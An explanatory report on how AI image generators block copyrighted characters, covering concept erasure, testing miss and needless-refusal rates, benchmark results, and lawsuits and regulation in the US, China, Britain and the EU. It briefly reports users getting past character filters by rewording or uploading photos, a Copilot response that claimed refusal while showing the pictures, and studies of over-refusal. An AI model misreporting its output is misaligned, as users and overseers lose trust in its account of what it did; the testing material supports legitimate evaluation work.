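Removing Mario from a model can also damage its pictures of Luigi, moustaches and cartoon men in general, because the model uses some of the same weights to draw them. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" also affected pictures of a red bus. Removal can also be incomplete, since erasing "car" left the model able to draw a "red car". By analogy, a developer who removes "Mario" can't assume that the model will no longer draw "Mario on a go-kart".

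The damage to other characters varies greatly with the method. *GEM* (2026) compares three ways of removing Stitch, the blue alien from Disney's *Lilo & Stitch*, from a FLUX model, and measures how often the model could still draw Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy. A method called EraseFlow removed Stitch completely, but the average score for the other three characters fell from 100 to about 31. The older method ESD kept that score at about 83. GEM's own method kept it at 90, though Stitch still appeared in 2 of 100 pictures.

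Losing Pikachu as a side effect might not matter to an operator that meant to block him anyway, but it would matter a lot to one with a licence for him. The same kind of damage could also affect things that nobody owns. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), removal guided by pictures of the target can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Removal guided only by text can instead block too little, because differently worded prompts can bring the character back.

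A developer should therefore test removal with more than the character's name alone. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes such a test for Mario. It uses 1,000 pictures generated from prompts that range from "A photo of Mario" to scenes with Princess Peach. The test also uses 1,000 other prompts to check whether the model can still draw ten other characters, including Sonic and Buzz Lightyear.

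The main advantage of removing a character from the model itself is that every copy of the model includes the change. Someone who downloads it can't switch the removal off like a filter, and would have to retrain the model to get Mario back. This is a disadvantage for an operator that later obtains a licence, because it would need the old weights or a custom model trained on the studio's own pictures.

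### Leaving the character out of the training data

In principle, the cleanest solution is to train the model on data that doesn't include Mario. The developer would search the captions for his name, use image-recognition software to find pictures of him with other captions, and delete both groups. This adds a large sorting job before a new model can be trained. An existing model would have to be retrained from scratch, which Alkhatib and colleagues say is often too expensive, and some developers no longer have all the original data.

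Filtering Mario out of the training images doesn't have to be perfect. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needed a few hundred pictures to imitate a face well, so a few dozen overlooked pictures of Mario might do little harm. But the software would have to find him on lunch boxes, in shop windows and at costume parties. CommonCanvas learned to draw Spider-Man from openly licensed photographs alone. Filtering the training data also wouldn't help when users upload pictures of Mario.

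Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should worry less about what a model has learned and more about what it produces. They would prefer a statistical guarantee on the output, for example that no more than one picture in 100 shows Mario. To provide that guarantee, an operator would test the generator on a sample of prompts and adjust its safeguards until the rate was low enough. Such guarantees typically assume that future prompts will resemble the sample. This assumption may be reasonable for parents making birthday cards, but it fails when users start looking for wordings the operator didn't test.

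## Testing for missed characters and needless refusals

An image generator's restrictions can fail in two ways. They can miss a protected character they should have blocked, or they can needlessly refuse a lawful or permitted request, such as one for a birthday picture that includes a cousin named Elsa. Testers have to measure both failures, because a generator that refused every request would have no misses.

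### The two error rates

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of requests the restrictions should have stopped. The needless refusal rate is the number of needless refusals divided by the number of lawful or permitted requests. Lawful or permitted requests are usually far more common, so even a low needless refusal rate can mean many needless refusals.

In this invented example, users make 1,000,000 requests, 2 per cent of which are for a protected character. The filter misses 5 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest.

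| Request | Refused | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks a protected character | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Anything else | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |

The needless refusal rate is a fifth of the miss rate, but there are almost ten needless refusals for every miss. About a third of the 28,800 refusals went to people who hadn't asked for anything forbidden.

When a filter relies on a threshold, lowering the rate of missed characters tends to raise the rate of needless refusals, and vice versa. The scores for pictures of Elsa overlap with those for pictures of other blond girls, so any threshold within the overlap misses some pictures of Elsa and blocks some of the other girls.

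Suppose the operator in the example lowers the threshold, which halves the misses to 500 but triples the needless refusal rate to 3 per cent. The filter now refuses 29,400 lawful requests, or about 39 more for each additional character it stops. An operator might accept that, since a single miss can bring a legal letter from Disney, while people whose lawful requests are refused rarely take legal action. This also makes needless refusals easy to neglect unless somebody counts them.

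### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester requests protected characters 50 times and never gets one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is:

(1 − p)⁵⁰

With p at 6 per cent, this comes to about 4.5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the tester can therefore barely rule out a miss rate of 6 per cent and can't rule out 5 per cent, which meant 1,000 misses in the example above.

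If a test finds no misses, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A tester who wants to show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A single miss is enough to prove that a block sometimes fails, so small tests are more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none.

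The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble users' actual requests. Running one prompt for Elsa fifty times tests that prompt well but provides very little evidence about how the generator handles requests for Moana.

### Choosing the requests

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, by researchers at Sony, is the most useful template for a test plan. They ran 1,809 prompts covering 116 fictional characters, 46 celebrities and 39 logos. Of the nine prompts for each name, one used the name alone, two added a description, and six described the character, person or logo without naming it. The researchers also sorted the names by region and popularity.

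Their test had no uploaded pictures and no lawful requests for comparison, so it can't measure needless refusals. The plan below adds both.

| What to vary | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fame | Include household names, moderately known characters and webcomic characters. | A list that covers only the obvious names |
| Country | Include characters from several countries, not only Hollywood's. | Gaps in the operator's knowledge |
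| Owner | Include studios that have complained, studios that haven't, and individual creators. | A block built from complaints |
| Type of request | Name the character, describe it, and upload a picture of it. | Which check is doing the work |
| Lawful requests | Pair each forbidden request with a similar lawful one. | Needless refusals |
| Repeats | Run every request at least five times, and note the date. | Results that depend on luck |

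The Sony researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to generate their list of names, and they admit that the "less mainstream" names are probably not very obscure. A small language model can't list a character that isn't in its training data, such as the fox in a waistcoat. A tester could ask independent illustrators to supply characters instead.

Descriptions need checking too. One description that a language model wrote for the Sony test gave Wonder Woman golden hair, although her hair is dark. If a generator draws a blonde warrior from that description, the result doesn't show that the filter works.

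To test for needless refusals, a lawful request should resemble a forbidden one as closely as possible. "Elsa Schiaparelli in her studio" tests a name filter much better than "a bowl of fruit" does. Some requests can produce either error. The prompt "videogame, plumber" is lawful, so a refusal is needless, but a picture of Mario is a missed character. The generator should draw a different plumber. If the operator rewrites prompts, the tester should also record when a lawful request produces something noticeably different from what the user asked for.

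With 120 characters, three types of request and five runs of each, the plan needs 1,800 requests for protected characters. Adding an equal number of lawful requests brings the total to 3,600. At OpenAI's developer price of 21 cents an image, the test would cost about $760, a small expense for a company but a large one for an illustrator. The five runs of a request aren't independent, so the tester should also report how many of the 120 characters appeared at least once.

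### Recording refusals

Some refusals have nothing to do with copyright. Most of the commercial services in the Sony test returned an error code for filtered content, but the code didn't distinguish copyright from violence or sex. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead.

Image generators can fail on many ordinary requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment. A tester who used similar subjects as backgrounds for Elsa could mistake those refusals for a block on the character, unless they also ran the same scene without her.

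The tester also has to look at the pictures, because relying on the message alone can mean recording a miss as a refusal. In early 2024, Microsoft's Copilot told a journalist that it could not draw Mickey Mouse smoking, then displayed four pictures of him doing so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*.

### Who judges the pictures

People judge characters well but slowly, so large tests often use a model that can read images. The Sony researchers tried 14 such models on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled, and chose a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. It classified 67.7 per cent of them correctly. That figure and its F1 score, which reflects both missed pictures and false alarms, imply that it found about 86 per cent of the pictures with a character, celebrity or logo, and wrongly flagged nearly half of those without.

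Some of those false alarms may come from how the pictures were labeled. People checked each picture for the intended character, while the model checked for any character, celebrity or logo. If a picture meant to show Luigi showed Mario instead, correctly flagging Mario could have counted as a false alarm.

The judge's error rates on the labelled set cannot apply unchanged to the main test, where it flagged 44 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With a false-alarm rate of nearly half, it would have flagged more than that even if none of the pictures had shown anything protected. The labelled set probably contained more near misses, which are harder to judge. The results for each generator are therefore rough, and a difference of a few points between two generators means little.

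Two people should label a sample of the same pictures separately, so that the tester can see how often they agree with each other and with the model. Simple agreement is misleading when most pictures are clean. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people each flag 5 per cent of the pictures at random. They will still agree on 90.5 per cent of them, nearly always because both said "clean". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

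kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 95 per cent of the pictures, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. So 95 per cent agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The results also depend on what information the judge is given. The Sony researchers didn't give theirs the name of the requested character, because the name might have biased it. This is sensible for Mario, but the judge needs a reference picture to identify the fox in a waistcoat. Without one, the test will record images of obscure characters as successes for the filter.

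### Misses in March 2026

Amazon's Titan Image G2 was the strictest of the 14 models that the Sony researchers tested in March 2026. It refused about half of the prompts and produced a recognisable character, celebrity or logo for 17 per cent. Google's Imagen 4 refused 5 per cent and produced something recognisable for 49 per cent. The three Stability AI services refused about 1 per cent each, and the three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused none.

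A generator that refuses few prompts doesn't always let many characters through. DALL·E 3 refused 11 per cent of prompts, but the judge recognised something in the pictures for just 18 per cent. Prompt rewriting is a likely reason, since it removes characters without refusing the prompt.

Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 per cent of prompts that included a name, but far fewer that described the subject instead. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly all of those for characters and celebrities. Across all 14 models, 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains produced something recognisable 48 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for cartoon and comic characters and 28 per cent for video game characters.

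Famous names were refused only 1.2 times as often as less famous ones, though the researchers had expected a much larger gap. Famous characters still appeared 1.7 times as often. The models have probably learned them better, though the judge may also be better at recognising them.

Sony owns characters, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' generators copy them. But the researchers describe their method in detail, including its weaknesses, and warn that their prompts may have triggered more refusals than ordinary ones would. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models.

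### Needless refusals and their price

The most relevant benchmark for needless refusals is *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, May 2025). The researchers used language models to write 4,600 prompts that look harmful but are not, on nine subjects including copyright. They also turned a sample of these into harmful versions, so they could measure both needless refusals and failures to block harmful requests on matching prompts. Three other models voted on whether each picture was harmful.

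These are the results for copyright, from 200 prompts of each kind, or 100 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT:

| Generator | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts that produced a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 47% | 27% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 5.5% | 60% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3% | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 95.5% |

The systems in the first two rows use the same image model, but ChatGPT's stricter version let through fewer than half as many harmful pictures and refused more than eight times as many benign prompts. Across all subjects, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing benign prompts and handling harmful ones safely, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

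However, the trade-off does not always hold, since DALL·E 3 did better than Imagen 3 on both measures through the API. Moving a filter's threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but a filter that separates the two groups better can reduce both.

Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. These were unusually likely to be refused, so the 47 per cent doesn't show how often ChatGPT refuses lawful requests in general. The copyright prompts also cover material other than characters, such as software and video-game assets.

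Some of these refusals may have been justified. When the other four systems in the table answered the copyright prompts labelled benign, the judging models found harmful content at rates of 16.5 to 24.5 per cent. Yet people who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with more than 92 per cent of the "benign" labels in every subject. An innocent prompt can still produce an infringing picture, as the plumber example shows, and refusing it may then be a less serious mistake than producing the picture.

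Whether a refusal is needless also depends on the operator's rules. Cheng and colleagues treated educational use of copyrighted material as fair use, but a cautious company might not. They also show how to generate a different set of prompts for a company that allows only works by dead authors. That rule is simple to test, but it doesn't match copyright law, because copyright often continues after the author's death.

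The models in this benchmark are old, and the Sony test is newer but has no lawful prompts, so neither gives both error rates for a generator that people use today.

### What journalists found

Press tests are much smaller, but they examine the product as ordinary users experience it. In early 2024, Tom's Hardware compared six generators. Only ChatGPT refused to draw named characters such as Darth Vader, but it still drew Mario and Sonic from generic descriptions. Some results changed between runs. For instance, Bing's image generator sometimes rejected a prompt as unsafe and then accepted it on another try.

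ChatGPT was still inconsistent in October 2025. Landymore reported in *It’s Still Ludicrously Easy to Generate Copyrighted Characters on ChatGPT* that it refused to draw Snoopy on copyright grounds, then drew him after a slight change to the request. It also drew at least six other characters, including Garfield and SpongeBob. A reliable output filter would have blocked Snoopy however the request was worded, so the refusal probably came from an earlier check of the request's wording. Landymore doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the restrictions sometimes failed but not how often.

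Google's block on Disney characters was also uneven. In February 2026, Haughton tested eight characters for *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*. Gemini refused Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck. Haughton noticed that brands Disney had bought, such as Marvel and *Star Wars*, seemed particularly likely to be blocked. That can't fully explain the refusals, because Elsa, Bambi and Moana come from Disney's own films. Public domain status can't fully explain which characters Gemini drew either, because the earliest Mickey is in the public domain in the United States but Donald isn't.

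The wording may also have mattered, because Haughton requested the three classic characters at Disney parks but doesn't mention a setting for the other five. A tester could separate the two explanations by requesting Elsa at a Disney park and Donald somewhere else, and running each request several times.

Uploaded pictures were another gap. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* reported that some users got around the block and obtained Buzz Lightyear by starting from a photo of him. The article doesn't give the number of attempts. A test that used only typed names would have missed this problem.

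### What companies publish

OpenAI can run much larger tests, and its September 2026 system card for Images 2.5 reports some of them. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main model, 77.0 per cent of these prompts produced an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The card also gives these rates for each of its nine policy categories, none of which covers copyright.

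Where the card does report rates, it omits the number of prompts in each category, so the best results are hard to interpret. For extremism, the share of forbidden pictures shown was 0.00 per cent. The other percentages in that category are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, and if there were only 39, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that sample sizes differ and affect the precision of the results.

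Even with a category for copyright, the test wouldn't measure needless refusals, because every prompt in it was meant to break a rule. OpenAI can measure those too, as it showed in March 2025 when it tested the chat model's refusals, but it didn't report results for characters from that test.

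## What courts and regulators ask of the restrictions

US copyright law doesn't require image generators to filter characters, and it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for filters. Filters matter in a lawsuit because they bear on whether the operator could have stopped the copying and whether it wanted it to happen. A Chinese court has ordered an operator to block a character, and the European Union has a code of practice, signed by many large AI companies, that includes a duty about outputs.

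### The claim that Midjourney could have blocked characters

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. sued separately in September over characters such as Batman and Bugs Bunny, and the court combined the cases in November, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*.

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) argues that Midjourney already had the tools to block their characters. Midjourney answered requests for violence or nudity with a message that the "AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt", but it produced pictures of Yoda on request. The studios wanted Midjourney to reject prompts for their characters and to screen finished pictures, as other generators did, and had asked for such measures before suing. Disney's letter named Buzz Lightyear,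 Groot and R2-D2, among others, but Midjourney released a new version of its model in April 2025 without blocking them.

The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself copies their characters, in training and each time it produces a picture. They also claim that Midjourney is secondarily liable, in case the court decides that users make the pictures. The missing filter is relevant to each claim in a different way.

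| Claim | What the studios have to show | How a filter would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney made the copies. | It would reduce the number of copies but not excuse the ones it missed. |
| Vicarious infringement | Midjourney could control its users' copying and profited directly from it. | The filter for nudity suggests that Midjourney has control. A serious filter for characters would show that it used that control. |
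| Contributory infringement | As the studios first argued it, Midjourney knew of the copying and encouraged or materially helped it. | The studios cite the missing filter as a simple step that Midjourney failed to take. |

The studios ask for up to $150,000 per infringed work, the maximum for wilful infringement. The ordinary maximum is $30,000. Damages are set per work, so a thousand pictures copied from one film count only once. At the highest rate, 100 works would cost Midjourney $15 million, or 5 per cent of its 2024 revenue, which the complaint puts at $300 million.

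An injunction could hurt Midjourney more. The studios want the court to bar it from offering its image service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". Georgetown Law expects that this would shut down the whole service, at least temporarily. The request doesn't define "appropriate", so the court would have to decide whether, for example, a list of blocked names was enough.

### Midjourney's answer

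In its August 2025 answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) admitted that it could moderate prompts and that it had taken no measures specific to the studios' works, but it denied that the law required any. The two sides therefore largely agree that Midjourney did not filter characters, and their dispute is about whether it had to.

Midjourney says it can't know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner notifies it and it learns what the user does with the picture. Someone who generates Darth Vader might be making fan art, trying out an idea or mocking the film. Midjourney's terms of service forbid infringement, and the company places the responsibility on users. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), entertainment lawyer Kelsey Farish called it a "weak argument" to give consumers the means to misbehave and then leave it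 to them to follow the law, though she added that not every copy is unlawful.

Midjourney is right that software can't determine a user's purpose from an image. That is a good reason to allow some requests for Darth Vader, but not to allow all of them after the copyright owner has objected.

Midjourney also says the studios should have used its complaints procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. The DMCA protects an online service from damages over material its users post, as long as the service doesn't know about the specific infringing item, or removes it promptly once it does. The studios would have had to list each picture and its web address. Like OpenAI's complaint form, this procedure removes one picture of Yoda but doesn't prevent the generator from making another.

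The DMCA may not protect image generators at all. YouTube stores videos that its users made elsewhere, whereas Midjourney's own computers produce the pictures. The lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed disagreed on whether that difference rules out protection.

### Fair use for a generated picture

Midjourney's other main defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and how the use affects the market for that work. They ask in particular whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose.

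The fair use defence is stronger for training than for outputs. Midjourney cites two rulings from June 2025, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, in which judges found it highly transformative to train language models on books. But Brooklyn Law School points out that the plaintiffs in those cases hadn't shown that the models reproduced their books. The studios suing Midjourney, by contrast, include many generated images in their complaint that look like their characters.

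The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* also counts against Midjourney. The court rejected a fair use defence for Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince because the portrait served the same commercial purpose as the photograph it was based on. Disney licenses pictures of Elsa for products such as birthday cards, and a generated picture of Elsa on a card serves the same purpose.

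Other pictures would be easier to defend. A satirist who draws Darth Vader as a tax inspector has a different purpose from Disney's licensees. Because fair use depends on how a picture is used, the studios may have to argue about each picture separately, according to Bloomberg Law. The lawyer Randall McCarthy told the outlet that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you're done painting", because users may change a generated picture before they do anything with it. That comparison fits the user better than Midjourney, which has already delivered its finished product and collected the subscription fee by the time the picture appears.

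The studios' own use of AI has become a side dispute. Midjourney says that dozens of its subscribers have email addresses from the studios, and that companies that profit from such tools can't fairly sue over them. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests. Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling. It argued, according to Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026), that if the studios train models on other people's works, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair. Even so, that would be weak evidence that selling pictures of characters such as Yoda is fair.

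### How *Cox v. Sony* narrowed the claim

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case between record companies and Cox Communications, an internet provider whose subscribers had pirated music. The court held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The decision was unanimous, but Justice Sotomayor argued separately for keeping a broader test (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

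This weakens the argument about missing filters. The studios had claimed that Midjourney knew of the copying from their letters and didn't take simple steps against it. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains that after *Cox*, knowing that customers will infringe isn't enough. An operator that ignores a letter about Elsa therefore isn't liable for contributory infringement on that ground alone. The ruling left the other two claims in place. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2026) reports that a court has since held that contributory and vicarious infringement are the only kinds of secondary liability, and that encouraging infringement is a form of contributory infringement.

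AI companies have had mixed results with *Cox*. In August 2026 Judge Stein refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). NVIDIA failed to get a contributory claim dismissed. Its toolkit for building language models allegedly included small programs that downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. The court focused on those programs rather than the whole toolkit, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. By the same reasoning, an image generator with many lawful uses might still face a contributory claim over a menu of ready-made *Star Wars* prompts.

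In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim, arguing that the studios hadn't alleged that it affirmatively encouraged users to infringe (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that Midjourney had ignored vicarious liability in its motion (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026).

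Much of the dispute concerns the Explore page, a searchable gallery on Midjourney's website. According to Disney and Universal, a search for "Darth Vader" returned Midjourney-generated pictures of him, and the page displayed the prompts used to make its pictures so that others could make similar ones. The studios call this advertising. Midjourney admits that the gallery may show users' pictures and that people can search it, but denies promoting infringement. A gallery of users' pictures seems weaker evidence of intent than an advertisement. Still, a company that displays the prompt with each picture of Darth Vader can't easily claim to be indifferent to whether people make more.

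The motion was still pending before Judge Kronstadt in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If Midjourney wins, the direct infringement claim will continue, and the studios read the motion as leaving the vicarious infringement claim in place too. Midjourney's admission that it can moderate prompts would then help the studios prove control.

### The order to hand over the training data

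On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge Richlin approved an agreement between the studios and Midjourney about Midjourney's training data. According to PayAuthors' summary of the terms, Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions and any lists of numbers Midjourney kept to represent the pictures. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios may question that person. The two sides share the cost.

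The order will let the studios search the captions for "Elsa" and count the results, though it doesn't make Midjourney remove or filter anything. Midjourney has said that only a small fraction of its several billion training pictures may contain frames from the studios' films and programmes, but that could still be millions of pictures. The captions may also show how easily Midjourney could have found and excluded the characters, which the studios cite as another sign of control.

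### The MiniMax ruling

The same studios are suing MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI generates images and short videos. On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

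Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning. The defendants, based in Shanghai and Singapore, denied that a US court had jurisdiction over them. The judge found that their application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough at this stage. The defendants also argued that the studios hadn't shown copyright in the characters separate from the films. He applied the Batmobile case and found that the complaint named dozens of characters that qualified for their own protection.

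The judge looked at sample outputs that the studios' lawyers had generated and found it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios also alleged that the pictures often contained costumes, accessories and other details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Such details make it harder to treat the user as the only author of the copy, since someone who types only a character's name hasn't described them.

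The judge decided contributory liability on the basis of MiniMax's advertising. The company promoted Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", showed the studios' superheroes in its advertisements, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with pictures of the characters. The judge held that these were affirmative steps to induce infringement, the kind of conduct that *Cox* requires. Midjourney had objected in its answer that the complaint against it gave no examples of such marketing, so the ruling may not help the studios much in that case.

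The decision only lets the lawsuit continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and MiniMax can still contest them. The decision matters to an operator's marketing department as much as to its engineers, because a filter that blocks Spider-Man would help little in court if the company's advertisements showed him.

### The Ultraman judgments in China

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on how well a character filter has to work, a question US courts have not yet reached. A company with the exclusive Chinese rights to Ultraman, a character from Japanese television, had sued the operator of a website that sold AI-generated pictures. The operator used another company's model through a software connection and had not trained it.

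The court found that the site had copied Ultraman. It treated pictures that mixed his features with new ones as unauthorised adaptations. It also found that the operator hadn't taken reasonable care, because the site had no channel for complaints, didn't warn users about infringing other people's rights, and didn't clearly label its pictures as AI-generated. These duties were based on China's interim rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023.

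The operator had started to filter keywords during the case, but other words connected with Ultraman still produced pictures of him. (There are dozens of Ultramen, and many have their own names, such as Tiga.) The court therefore ordered the operator to keep filtering until users who entered Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way could no longer get pictures substantially similar to the protected ones. Blocking a long list of keywords doesn't meet this standard if Ultraman still appears.

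"Normal" use presumably excludes people who work hard to get around the filter. The order is less clear about someone who describes a silver giant with glowing oval eyes without naming him. The court refused to make the operator delete Ultraman from the training data, because the operator hadn't trained the model. It awarded the owner 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including expenses. For a small company, building the filter probably cost more than the damages.

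The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a different kind of service in September 2024, in a case brought by the same rights holder. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing model a new subject. Other users could then use it to make more pictures of him. The court held the platform liable for helping users infringe, because it should have known what they were doing and didn't take the necessary measures. It found that the platform hadn't infringed directly, since users supplied the pictures and made the new ones. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

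The Hangzhou judges made the platform's duty depend on factors such as the kind of service, how it earned money, how famous the character was and how visible the infringement was. They didn't prescribe a particular filter. Ultraman is very famous in China, and the platform displayed the infringing material prominently. On this reasoning, a platform would have a weaker duty to spot a little-known character, such as the fox in a waistcoat, at least until its illustrator complained.

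Neither judgment formally binds other Chinese courts. Both are stricter than *Cox*, under which a US platform would not be liable for contributory infringement merely because it should have known about the infringement.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain, claiming among other things that the outputs of Stable Diffusion reproduced its photographs. Getty dropped this claim before the trial ended, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty used to support it. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that the block had given Getty the result it wanted on that claim.

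Blocking the prompts ended the claim because it met this claimant's demand, so the High Court never decided whether the outputs infringed copyright, who would have been responsible for them, or whether blocking a set of known prompts would have been enough. A slightly different prompt might have produced the same photograph, and such a block cannot affect the copies of Stable Diffusion that people run on their own computers.

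Getty also dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It lost its remaining copyright claim. The judge held that Stable Diffusion isn't an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model doesn't store or reproduce them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a US judge had found the opposite theory plausible enough to proceed. In December 2025 the UK judge gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on that point, which concerns the model and not its outputs.

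The judge's trademark findings bear more directly on filters. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with a version of Getty's or iStock's watermark. Stability argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The judge disagreed, since Stability had trained the model and could have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data. She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope", and they rest on trademark law. But a claimant in a later copyright case could similarly argue that a developer is responsible for pictures of a character such as Elsa because it controlled the training data.

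### The duty in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from generating outputs that infringe copyright or related rights under EU law by reproducing protected training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else.

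The wording lets the company choose its method. It doesn't mention keyword lists or output filters, or specify a miss rate. Because the duty refers to "training content", it doesn't clearly cover a character that the model copies only from a user's upload, such as the fox in a waistcoat.

Another measure requires signatories to name a contact point, accept electronic complaints from rights holders, and handle well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. This would help an illustrator more than a duty to filter, because she could at least tell the company that her character exists. The code doesn't guarantee that the company will then block the character.

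The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Bria, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. Midjourney wasn't on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Signing is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means. The Commission's guidelines classify a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations, so the requirement can apply to large image models.

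These obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model and require changes. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't award damages, so a character's owner still has to sue for them in a national court.

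### What each source requires

| Source | Keyword blocking | Output checks | Complaints channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios v. Midjourney (US, pending) | The studios demand it. Nothing yet settled. | The studios demand them. Nothing yet settled. | Midjourney has one. The sides dispute whether the studios had to use it. |
| Studios v. MiniMax (US, May 2026) | Nothing yet settled | Nothing yet settled | Nothing yet settled |
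| *Cox v. Sony* (US, March 2026) | Not required to avoid contributory liability, unless the operator intends infringement | The same | Not required, though protection under the DMCA depends on having one |
| Guangzhou Internet Court (China, February 2024) | Required | No particular check, but normal prompts must not produce the character | Required |
| Hangzhou courts (China, 2024) | Necessary measures, which depend on the service and the character's fame | The same | No specific rule |
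| *Getty v. Stability AI* (UK, November 2025) | Stability blocked Getty's prompts. The court didn't rule on whether it had to. | Nothing yet settled | Nothing yet settled |
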